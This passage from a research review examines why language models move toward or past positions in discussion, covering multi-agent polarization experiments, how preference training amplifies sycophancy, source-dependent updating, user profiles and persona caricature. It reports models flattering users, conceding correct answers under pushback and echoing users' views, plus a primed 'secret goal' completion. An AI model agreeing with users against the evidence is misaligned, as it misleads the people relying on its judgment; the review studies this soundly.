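| Would rather say what it thinks than end up in the middle (value expression) | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| The question is one of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Cares about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |

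(One run with value expression produced no final rating, so that row covers 23 configurations.)

Conformity had the only effect that the study counts as established, meaning that its 90% interval excludes zero in the predicted direction. But the evidence for new arguments was almost as strong. The study also reports each effect divided by its standard deviation across configurations, a figure it calls control power ($CP$). With $N = 24$ configurations, this gives an approximate standard error:

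$$SE = \frac{\text{effect}}{CP \times \sqrt{N}}$$

For conformity, the control power is 0.39 and the standard error is about 0.12, so the 90% interval for the drop runs from about 0.03 to 0.43. For new arguments, the control power is 0.30, and the interval for the rise runs from about −0.02 to 0.40. The first interval barely excludes zero and the second barely includes it, which is too small a difference to conclude that conformity matters in these groups and new arguments don't.

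The new-arguments sentence made the agents more willing to accept a new argument but did not supply one. New arguments can't have come up often, because the four agents took an average of 2.5 speaking turns in total, so at least one usually said nothing before the group agreed. Value expression raised the number of turns to two and a half times the baseline without making the ratings clearly more extreme, so short discussions are not the whole explanation.

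The drop under conformity is also larger than simple averaging predicts, since the average would not change if every agent moved to 1.5. Perhaps the agents at 2 and 3 were more likely to respond as if they were delaying the group, and so changed their positions more often. The prompts' wording had effects of a similar size, with one version of the agents' profiles moving the baseline to −0.44.

None of the five sentences described a wish to be at least as far in the favored direction as the others, so the experiment doesn't test social comparison directly. It does show that a group of models with a clear lean doesn't necessarily become more extreme through discussion. The requirement to agree can't fully explain this, because Moscovici and Zavalloni's students also had to agree, and they did become more extreme.

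### Groups with members who never move

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) report the opposite result in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*. They had 50 copies of Llama 3.2 discuss AI safety regulation, vaccine mandates, stricter immigration policy and action on climate change. Most started at −1, 0 or +1 on a scale from −2 to +2. Up to ten others stayed at +2 throughout. In each of ten rounds, every agent saw all the others' ratings and reasons, and those not fixed at +2 could change their rating by at most one point. They ran every version 15 times.

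With ten fixed agents, the others moved up by 1.49 to 1.92 points on average, depending on the topic. Berjawi and colleagues call this amplification because it is much larger than the 0.47 points in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of opinion change. In that model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the others' opinions and their own starting opinion, which here had half the weight.

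The comparison depends heavily on that choice. If the agents don't hold on to their starting opinions at all and simply adopt the average of the 49 others in each round, then with $b$ fixed agents their average $x$ after $k$ rounds follows from

$$2 - x_k = \left(\frac{49 - b}{49}\right)^k (2 - x_0)$$

The table compares this with the reported shifts after ten rounds, assuming that the agents start at 0 on average.

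| Fixed agents | Friedkin-Johnsen | Plain averaging | AI safety | Vaccines | Immigration | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

Plain averaging comes much closer to the reported figures, especially with six or ten fixed agents. A minority that never moves will eventually pull everyone who averages to its own position. The result is therefore good evidence of convergence but shows no overshoot, which was impossible because the fixed agents were at the top of the scale. The fixed agents' reasons may also have persuaded the others, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no condition with ratings alone.

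Averaging doesn't explain the top row, where the agents moved well toward agreement on three topics with no stubborn agents in the group. The political leanings of Llama 3.2 probably don't explain this either, because the agents moved toward stricter immigration policy as well as toward vaccine mandates and climate action, and these positions don't usually go together politically. In all three cases, the agents moved toward agreeing with the proposal. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, found a similar bias in simulated debates, where agents were more easily persuaded by opinions that agreed with the way the discussion was framed. Fixing the stubborn agents at −2, which Berjawi and colleagues suggest as a next step, would help separate the tendency to agree from the influence of the minority.

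The agents' language also became more like that of the fixed agents. Berjawi and colleagues used software to compare the meaning of the agents' written reasons and found high similarity even where the ratings had moved only moderately. They conclude that a group of models can sound more unanimous than it is. This is plausible, since each agent had just read the fixed agents' reasons and could easily reuse their wording. But text similarity and ratings are measured on different scales, which weakens the claim that language converged more than opinion.

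### Groups that have to choose the same word

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups in which agents saw one another's choices but no reasons for them. Two agents at a time each picked one of two words, such as "her" or "his", and gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The researchers tested eleven pairs of words with four models. For the larger groups, they measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, and then simulated the games from those probabilities.

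Groups often strengthened a preference that the single model already had. In other cases, they settled on one word when the model had no initial preference, or on the word it had initially preferred less. Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when it chose alone, but groups of six or more settled on "gay". The outcome was generally more predictable in larger groups, but the size at which it became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

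This is strong evidence that a group's behaviour can't be predicted from one model's first answer, but it has limited relevance to extreme opinions. The game rewards agents for matching, so it makes sense for them to follow whatever their partners chose recently. A group in which everyone says "her" has a strong convention, but no agent in it holds a more extreme view than before. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons, and bias still arose and grew with group size.

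Much of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from how researchers set up the group. The four agents in the RePair simulation could all change their positions, and they met in the middle. Berjawi and colleagues fixed some agents' positions at one end, and the rest moved toward them. Flint and colleagues rewarded agents for matching each other, and small preferences grew into conventions. In a simulation by Piao and colleagues (cited in Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*), agents formed ties with others who held similar views, and opinions polarized. Mäs and Flache's simulated people split into two camps under the same condition.

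Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, used a better measure of extremity than most. Agents with assigned personalities and opinions posted in a simulated online forum for five rounds. The researchers tracked the average distance from neutral on a scale from −2 to +2:

$$P_r = \sum_{s=-2}^{+2} |s|\, p_r(s)$$

where $p_r(s)$ is the share of agents with stance $s$ in round $r$. Unlike the plain average, this doesn't rise when a lone dissenter moves to neutral. It rose more in the small and medium-sized open models than in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as agents moved toward support or strong support. GPT-4o moved toward the majority in 19.45% of its chances to do so, compared with 3.13% for o1-mini, a model trained for reasoning.

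Groups of models can become more extreme on a suitable measure. But the measure also rises when a neutral agent joins the moderate supporters, which is convergence rather than overshoot. Detecting overshoot would require checking whether any agent moved past the most extreme position it had seen.

### Agreement without influence

Copies of the same model may also agree because they have the same weights, even if they don't influence one another. Shao (2026) tested this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, using a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao replaced each person in 100 recorded human groups with an agent that started from that person's answer. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

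Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the cards with unfamiliar ones but kept the logic the same, 98.7% of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed, but 74.0% agreed on a wrong answer, so high agreement did not show that the groups were right.

Shao then stopped the agents from seeing one another's messages. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so most of it depended on reading those messages. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91.0%. Those agents mostly gave the same answer without any contact, and an observer who saw only their discussions could easily have mistaken their agreement for social influence.

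These percentages don't carry over to questions like the plastics ban, because the puzzle has a correct answer and Shao reports that agents agreed too little on a subjective task. Simulated groups may also be useful for other purposes. For example, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to repeat foreign-policy experiments and found that changes to the scenario affected human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons.

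Hiding the messages would be just as useful in studies of disputed questions. In the experiment by Berjawi and colleagues, agents without a fixed minority moved toward agreement on three topics, but each also saw its own previous rating and reasons in every round. If an agent moved just as far over ten rounds alone, comparison with peers could not be the cause.

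## Agreement with the user

A person who pastes ten arguments for a plastics ban into a chat, and none against it, has probably shown which answer they want. A model that moves from 65 to 85 may be reacting to that hint more than to the arguments. That would be sycophancy, which means accommodating what a user appears to believe or want to an excessive degree. The usual explanation is that people reward agreement when they rate a model's answers during training.

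### From raters' choices to the model's answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the early case for this explanation. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user wrote that they really liked it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

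"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for the cause of models' tendency to agree with users in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and the crowdworkers also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

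A slight preference can still turn into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training. Suppose a user believes something false, and raters choose an answer that agrees over an equally well-written correction 60% of the time. Training first turns such choices into scores. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and fits the scores so that

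$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

A 60% preference therefore becomes a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of agreeing. The second step trains the language model toward high scores without letting it drift too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

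where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the probabilities before this training and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes. If the model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time at first, it agrees 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 5$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$. The raters' preference never went above 60%.

The increase in agreement depends heavily on how often the model agreed before preference training. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7% at $\beta = 5$. Preference training should therefore be able to increase agreement most on questions the model could easily have answered either way, which probably include many policy questions.

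For any feature $g$ of an answer, such as how strongly it endorses the user's view, the change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

so training strengthens whatever tends to occur in high-scoring answers. An overall preference for agreement does not guarantee that agreeing answers score higher. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine corrections 60% of the time each, but loses to a tenth, very clear one 98% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the nine wins are worth about 3.6 in log-odds and the one loss costs 3.9, so corrections score higher on average.

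The raters' bias also need not favour either side of a debate. The same people may reward support for the ban when the user supports it and opposition when the user opposes it, so a training set with equal numbers of supporters and opponents could still teach a model to agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts.

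They also checked public reward models. They took many factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30–40%. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies led to more agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

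### How much raters reward agreement

Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and depends on who does the rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored answers from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The answers came from the HH-RLHF data, votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

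| Preference data | All claims | Contested factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +9.8 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +7.8 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +1.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, although a model trained on such data could still learn more generally that agreement is rewarded. The contested claims, which have real evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, most resemble the plastics question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so the figures describe the preferences in the data, not what a model would learn from them.

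Developers also use language models as raters, and the raters' instructions can accidentally favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rules that emphasized the value and with rules that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. This 3-point gap was up from 0.3 points at step 10. But the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and for 20 randomly chosen values the gap went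 in both directions.

### Why plain agreement stops at the user's position

All of this explains why a model might move toward a user. It doesn't explain why it would move past one. Suppose the user's position on the ban is $u$, the model's baseline is $b$, and the reward for an answer $s$ falls with its distance from both:

$$R(s) = -(s - b)^2 - k(s - u)^2 \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad s^* = \frac{b + k u}{1 + k}$$

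With a baseline of 0, a user at +1 and $k = 3$, the best answer is 0.75. A larger $k$ brings it closer to +1 but never beyond, so agreement alone can't explain why a model would take a more extreme position than the user. Agreement can still move the model past the warranted stance, for instance if the user is at +3 for no good reason.

The model may overshoot because it misjudges what the user wants. If a user who mildly supports the ban (+1) pastes in ten forceful arguments for it, the model may place the user at +3. Agreeing with a user at +3 gives (0 + 3 × 3)/4 = 2.25, well past the user's actual position. This is plausible because Liu and colleagues found that models often read mild arguments as strong ones.

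The other possibility is that raters simply prefer more supportive answers. The reward might then be $-(s - b)^2 + c s$, which is highest at $s = b + c/2$. With a baseline of $b = +1$ and $c = 2$, the model answers +2 even if the user is only at +1.

The research on preference data leaves this second possibility open. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia define agreement as a strength between 0 and 1, so their general formula covers enthusiasm, but they treat agreement as yes or no when they analyse the raters' bias. The Meta study comes closer to measuring enthusiasm with its 0-to-6 scale. However, raters might prefer a neutral answer over a challenge without preferring an enthusiastic endorsement over a mild one, and the overall gaps don't distinguish between these preferences. The scale also gives its top score to any explicit endorsement, so "Yes, a small charge on bags makes sense" would score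 the same as "Yes, and we should ban plastic altogether".

In Jiang and colleagues' debates, the chatbot moved toward its human opponent's position and stopped around neutral. This looks more like plain agreement than overshooting, although few of those users left it room to go further.

An experimenter could test this directly with public reward models by writing answers at 0, +1, +2 and +3 in the same tone, all replying to a user who says they are at +1, and comparing the scores. The scores should peak at +1 if the model rewards plain agreement, but keep rising if it rewards enthusiasm. A second test could separate enthusiasm from misjudgment by asking the language model, in a separate conversation, to estimate the user's position from the same text. An answer beyond the user's position but not beyond the estimate would point to misjudgment, while an answer beyond both would need another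 explanation.

### The same false claim from different sources

Cisneros-Velarde's swapped arguments removed the reasons and the hint about the user's opinion at the same time. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, kept the claim and varied its source. They tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own. They then added one sentence supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. In one version, the user said "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others, the claim came from a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

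The models followed false claims from all of these sources. They followed experts and references far more often than the user, and the user somewhat more often than an unqualified third party such as the friend. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time). The lookup tool was especially influential, but for most models a user reporting the tool's answer had nearly as much effect.

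In another test, the user and a second source each backed a different wrong answer. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If they were simply pleasing the user, they should have chosen the user's answer more often.

In another test, the researchers varied who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and might reply, or that only a private grader would ever see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. To check that the models had understood, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and added a small game in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see the response.

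This is good evidence against the idea that models adjust their factual answers to please whoever is reading. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training causes the agreement, because preference training could give a model a general habit of agreeing even when nobody's approval is at stake. Telling the models in both conditions that only correctness counted may also have reduced any difference between the conditions. Named ballots did change some models' votes in the conformity experiment described earlier, so the audience may matter more in other tasks.

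Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then asked whether models that resist the user also resist good information. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model had answered wrongly and was then given the right answer as a suggestion. Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a reliable source. Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time from the user and 98% from a reliable source.

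Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 if only the user's influence is considered, but reliable sources also had little influence on it, even when they were right. Sonnet 5 accepted most suggestions but distinguished more between sources. Measured in odds, a reliable source was about 14 times as effective as the user with Sonnet 5, but only about 1.4 times as effective with Opus 5. Differences between models could reflect how confident they were in their first answers, so the researchers also tested the same models with added instructions against sycophancy. The instructions reduced the influence of both the user and reliable sources.

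### Weights that serve both behaviours

To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed a few weights from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model gave in to an unsupported user. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce those answers if the weight were zero:

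$$\text{score}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ w\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} \right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which is higher when an answer is less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama's rate of giving in to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models kept most of their general abilities, including the ability to learn made-up category labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not simply stopped using their context.

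However, the pruned models became less responsive to reliable sources, although the researchers had used no examples of such sources to choose which weights to prune. When Llama had started with a wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 6.14 before pruning and by only 2.86 after. The effect of a wrong answer from the user fell less, from 5.59 to 3.63, so pruning Llama reduced useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. In Qwen, the effect of the user's wrong answers fell more, from 16.37 to 9.42, while the effect of a reliable source's corrections fell from 24.86 to 18.72.

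The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

These results make it hard to treat sycophancy and in-context updating as rival explanations. A user's opinion is information, and a model that gives it too much weight is both updating and being sycophantic. Showing that a model moved toward the user therefore doesn't explain why it moved. For the plastics question, an experimenter could keep the ten arguments and change only the sentence that introduces them, attributing them to the user, a government review or an opponent the user wants to answer. Comparing the model's answers would show how much weight it gives each source.

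The study can't show whether any of this leads to more extreme positions, because no option in a multiple-choice question is more extreme than the one the source supports. The log-odds measure only the model's confidence in its answer.

It is also uncertain how far the shared machinery extends to opinions. The same pruning did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or agreement with users' moral and personal views. The average positivity of Llama's feedback stayed about the same (49.4% before pruning, 49.9% after), while Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. A question about a plastics ban is probably more like these tasks than a science quiz.

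### The user's opinion and Bayes' rule

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions without agreed answers. The models estimated the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that a custom was acceptable in a given country. Each model gave an estimate after seeing the evidence alone, after also reading that a person with a common first name believed in one outcome, and after reading instead that the user believed in it. The difference between the last two estimates isolates the effect of the belief coming from the user. The table gives both changes in log-odds.

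| Model | Adding a named person's opinion | Changing the named person to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.62 would take an estimate from 50% to 65%, and a change of 0.08 would take it to 52%. All six models gave the user extra weight, consistent with the small advantage users had over third parties in the multiple-choice study. For GPT-4o mini, though, most of the change came from being given an opinion, regardless of whose it was.

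To judge whether the movement was excessive, Atwell and colleagues compared each estimate with what the model's other answers implied. They asked the model how likely the outcome $X$ was before the evidence $E$, and how likely the evidence was if $X$ did or did not happen. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\, P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\, P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

Suppose the evidence justifies an estimate of 0.70. A model that estimates 0.80 has moved too far on the evidence, and if the user's opinion raises its estimate to 0.88, its error grows from 0.10 to 0.18. A model that estimates 0.60 has moved too little, so the same push to 0.68 cuts its error from 0.10 to 0.02, but only because the two mistakes happen to mostly cancel out.

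GPT-4o mini's typical error grew by 0.097 when it moved toward the user after over-updating, and shrank by 0.104 when it did so after under-updating. For Llama 3.2 3B, the error grew by 0.213 in the first case and shrank by 0.087 in the second. The changes over all cases were much smaller (−0.012 for GPT-4o mini and +0.037 for Llama 3.2 3B), so an overall average can hide a good deal of distortion.

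The first pattern is partly true by definition, since raising an estimate that is already too high must make it more wrong. The benchmark also gives the user's opinion no evidential weight, which is too strict if the user knows something relevant. Still, BASIL comes closer than the other sycophancy studies discussed here to measuring overshoot of the warranted stance, because it identifies cases where the user's opinion moved a model's estimate further beyond what its own stated probabilities supported. But it measures only the probability of a claim, so it can't show a model adopting a more extreme policy than the user's.

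### Memory and user profiles

A user may not need to state an opinion if the model has notes from earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State had 38 students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's complete conversation or a short profile distilled from it, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

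Without any context, the models gave such answers between 30% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 73% of the time (GPT 4.1 Mini). Profiles raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while the complete conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, conversations raised the rate by 25 points and profiles produced no clear change. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of their effect.

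Even unrelated conversations written by ChatGPT raised the rate of agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the content hardly seemed to matter for some models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no such general effect of length. Across 14 models, a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, and a profile of the wrong person changed it little. A matching profile placed directly before the question raised it by 7.0 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The two studies used different models and questions, so length may matter only for some models, but both support the idea that profiles increase agreement.

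On disputed political questions, a model's agreement with the user depends more on whether it can infer the user's views than on whether it has access to their past conversations. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as climate change and taxes. Students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4, without knowing whether the model had access to their conversations. Conversation history alone made no significant difference to the ratings. But the more accurately a model could describe a student's politics, the closer its explanations came to that student's views. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model could describe the student's views very accurately than when it could not describe them at all.

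MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a news article about the study, quotes Jain's warning that people who rely on a model for a long time may end up in an echo chamber. The study provides evidence that the model picks up the user's views and reflects them, but it did not test whether the user then becomes more extreme and makes the model more extreme in turn.

It does show that models can infer a user's politics from ordinary conversation and adjust their explanations to fit, an ability a model would first need in order to misjudge a user and overshoot. However, the rating scale could not detect overshoot because it could not record when an explanation went further than the student would. A student who mildly favours a carbon tax might rate an argument for banning petrol cars "somewhat dissimilar", the same rating they might give an argument against any carbon tax.

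## Continuing the kind of speaker the text implies

After nine arguments for a plastics ban, a text often continues with a tenth, and a model trained to predict text does better if it infers what kind of person is writing. The model may then answer the next question as that kind of person would, which is called role completion. This can happen even if the model doesn't find the text convincing and isn't trying to please anyone. If it mistakes a mild supporter of the ban for a zealous one, its answer can be much more extreme than the author's position.

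### Working out who is speaking

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article was a list of ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and then used it to generate new ones. Of these, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that activity to its average for the first type before the network began generating text, 89% of the output fitted that type.

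A model trained on people who disagree can learn each side's views separately instead of averaging them. It can then use the beginning of a text to identify which side is speaking.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) similarly describe a chatbot as starting with many characters that could fit the conversation, rather than choosing one in advance. Each new line rules some of them out. They compare this to twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object sticks to it, but a model may name a different object each time the user regenerates its final answer, as long as the object fits the answers already given. They focus on models that have had only pretraining, so their account leaves open how far later training fixes an assistant's character.

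Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They treat the later training as evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each example of a good reply makes some versions of the Assistant more probable and others less. They state that several versions remain possible after training, and the conversation narrows them down further. If a prompt contains many examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, those examples are strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to anything.

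In one example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This is the standard goal of the dangerous AI in thought experiments, and they think it very unlikely that Claude's training ever encouraged it. The model seems to have continued as the best-known character that fitted the opening words. This is a single example, and they say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

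### Six arguments in favour

An invented example shows how a model can overshoot an author even though its guess about the author is perfectly reasonable. Suppose people who write about the plastics ban come in three types. Balanced authors stand at 0 on the scale from −3 to +3, moderate supporters at +1 and zealous supporters at +3. They all draw on the same stock of ordinary arguments and differ only in how often they choose one that favours the ban. The model reads six arguments, all in favour. The probability of each type is then proportional to

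$$P(\text{type}) \times q^6$$

where $q$ is the chance that an author of this type chooses a favourable argument.

| Author | Position | Probability at the start | $q$ | Chance of six in a row | Probability after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | +1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.178 | 0.35 |
| Zealous | +3 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.886 | 0.59 |

The author's expected position starts at 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. It passes the moderate position of +1 after two arguments and reaches about 2.1 after six, although none of them was extreme. After ten arguments it would be 2.6.

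2.1 is a correct guess about the author's position, because it is the average among all authors who would write six favourable arguments in a row. But a moderate author writes such a list about 18% of the time, and a model that answers as the author it expects will then overshoot that author's position by more than a full point. It will probably overshoot the warranted stance too, because the user asked whether governments should ban plastics, and an author's zeal is not a reason to ban them.

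If the model in the example plays one author at a time, its repeated answers would be +3 about 59% of the time, +1 about 35% and 0 about 6%. It would never answer 2.1, which is the average. With the randomness turned off, it would always answer +3. If the model were persuaded instead, its answers would more naturally spread around a single value. Averaging the answers would hide the difference between these two patterns.

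A single opposing argument has an unusually large effect in this example because zealous authors almost never include one. If the seventh argument is against the ban, the probability of a zealous author drops from 0.59 to 0.09 and the expected position from 2.1 to 0.9. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 405B changed its answers about the Affordable Care Act so much when Triedman and Shmatikov added one argument on the other side. But Llama's answer crossed the midpoint, and the invented example doesn't reproduce that. Three favourable arguments give an expected position of 1.4, and adding one unfavourable argument lowers it only to 0.5, which is still on the favourable side.

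An experimenter can test whether a model is drawing conclusions about the author by telling it that the author is a student whose teacher assigned the side by coin toss. The arguments are then no evidence of the author's own position, so the shift from role completion should disappear. Any shift from persuasion should mostly remain, because the arguments are as good as before.

In a chat, however, the assistant speaks next, not the author of the arguments. Role completion can then affect the answer only if the text changes what kind of assistant the model predicts. The direction of that change isn't obvious, because in the forum discussions that models learn from, the person who replies to a campaigner may be an ally or an opponent.

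### Simulated partisans

A model playing a particular kind of person often exaggerates. Much of the evidence comes from studies that use models in place of survey respondents and give each model a persona, a short description of the person to play.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 play 15 personas in online forums and interviews. They call an answer a caricature if it is recognisably different from the model's default answer and exaggerates what is typical of the persona. For example, when GPT-4 played a nonbinary person commenting on computers and electronics, it wrote mostly about identity. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature, perhaps because a specific question gives the model something besides the persona to write about. In the forum setting, the conservative persona was among the most exaggerated. The study's caricature score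 compares an answer's wording with text typical of the persona and with text typical of the topic, so it doesn't measure how extreme the stated opinions are.

Later studies measured opinions directly. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys, and had the models answer the same questions. The gap between the average simulated Democrat and the average simulated Republican was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the gap among real respondents, depending on the model and survey. Simulated members of each party were also more alike than real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real respondents. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was furthest from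 the human figures on every measure. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one go, so its earlier answers may have influenced its later ones.

A model can produce this kind of extremity by giving the most likely answer to every question. Suppose 70% of a party's supporters take its side on each of five issues, and their views on the issues are independent. Then only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of them take its side on all five. A model that always gives the most likely answer takes the party's side on all five every time. Each answer is a reasonable guess about a supporter, but a party simulated this way is far more partisan than the real one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bang and colleagues drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities must have favored the party line too heavily.

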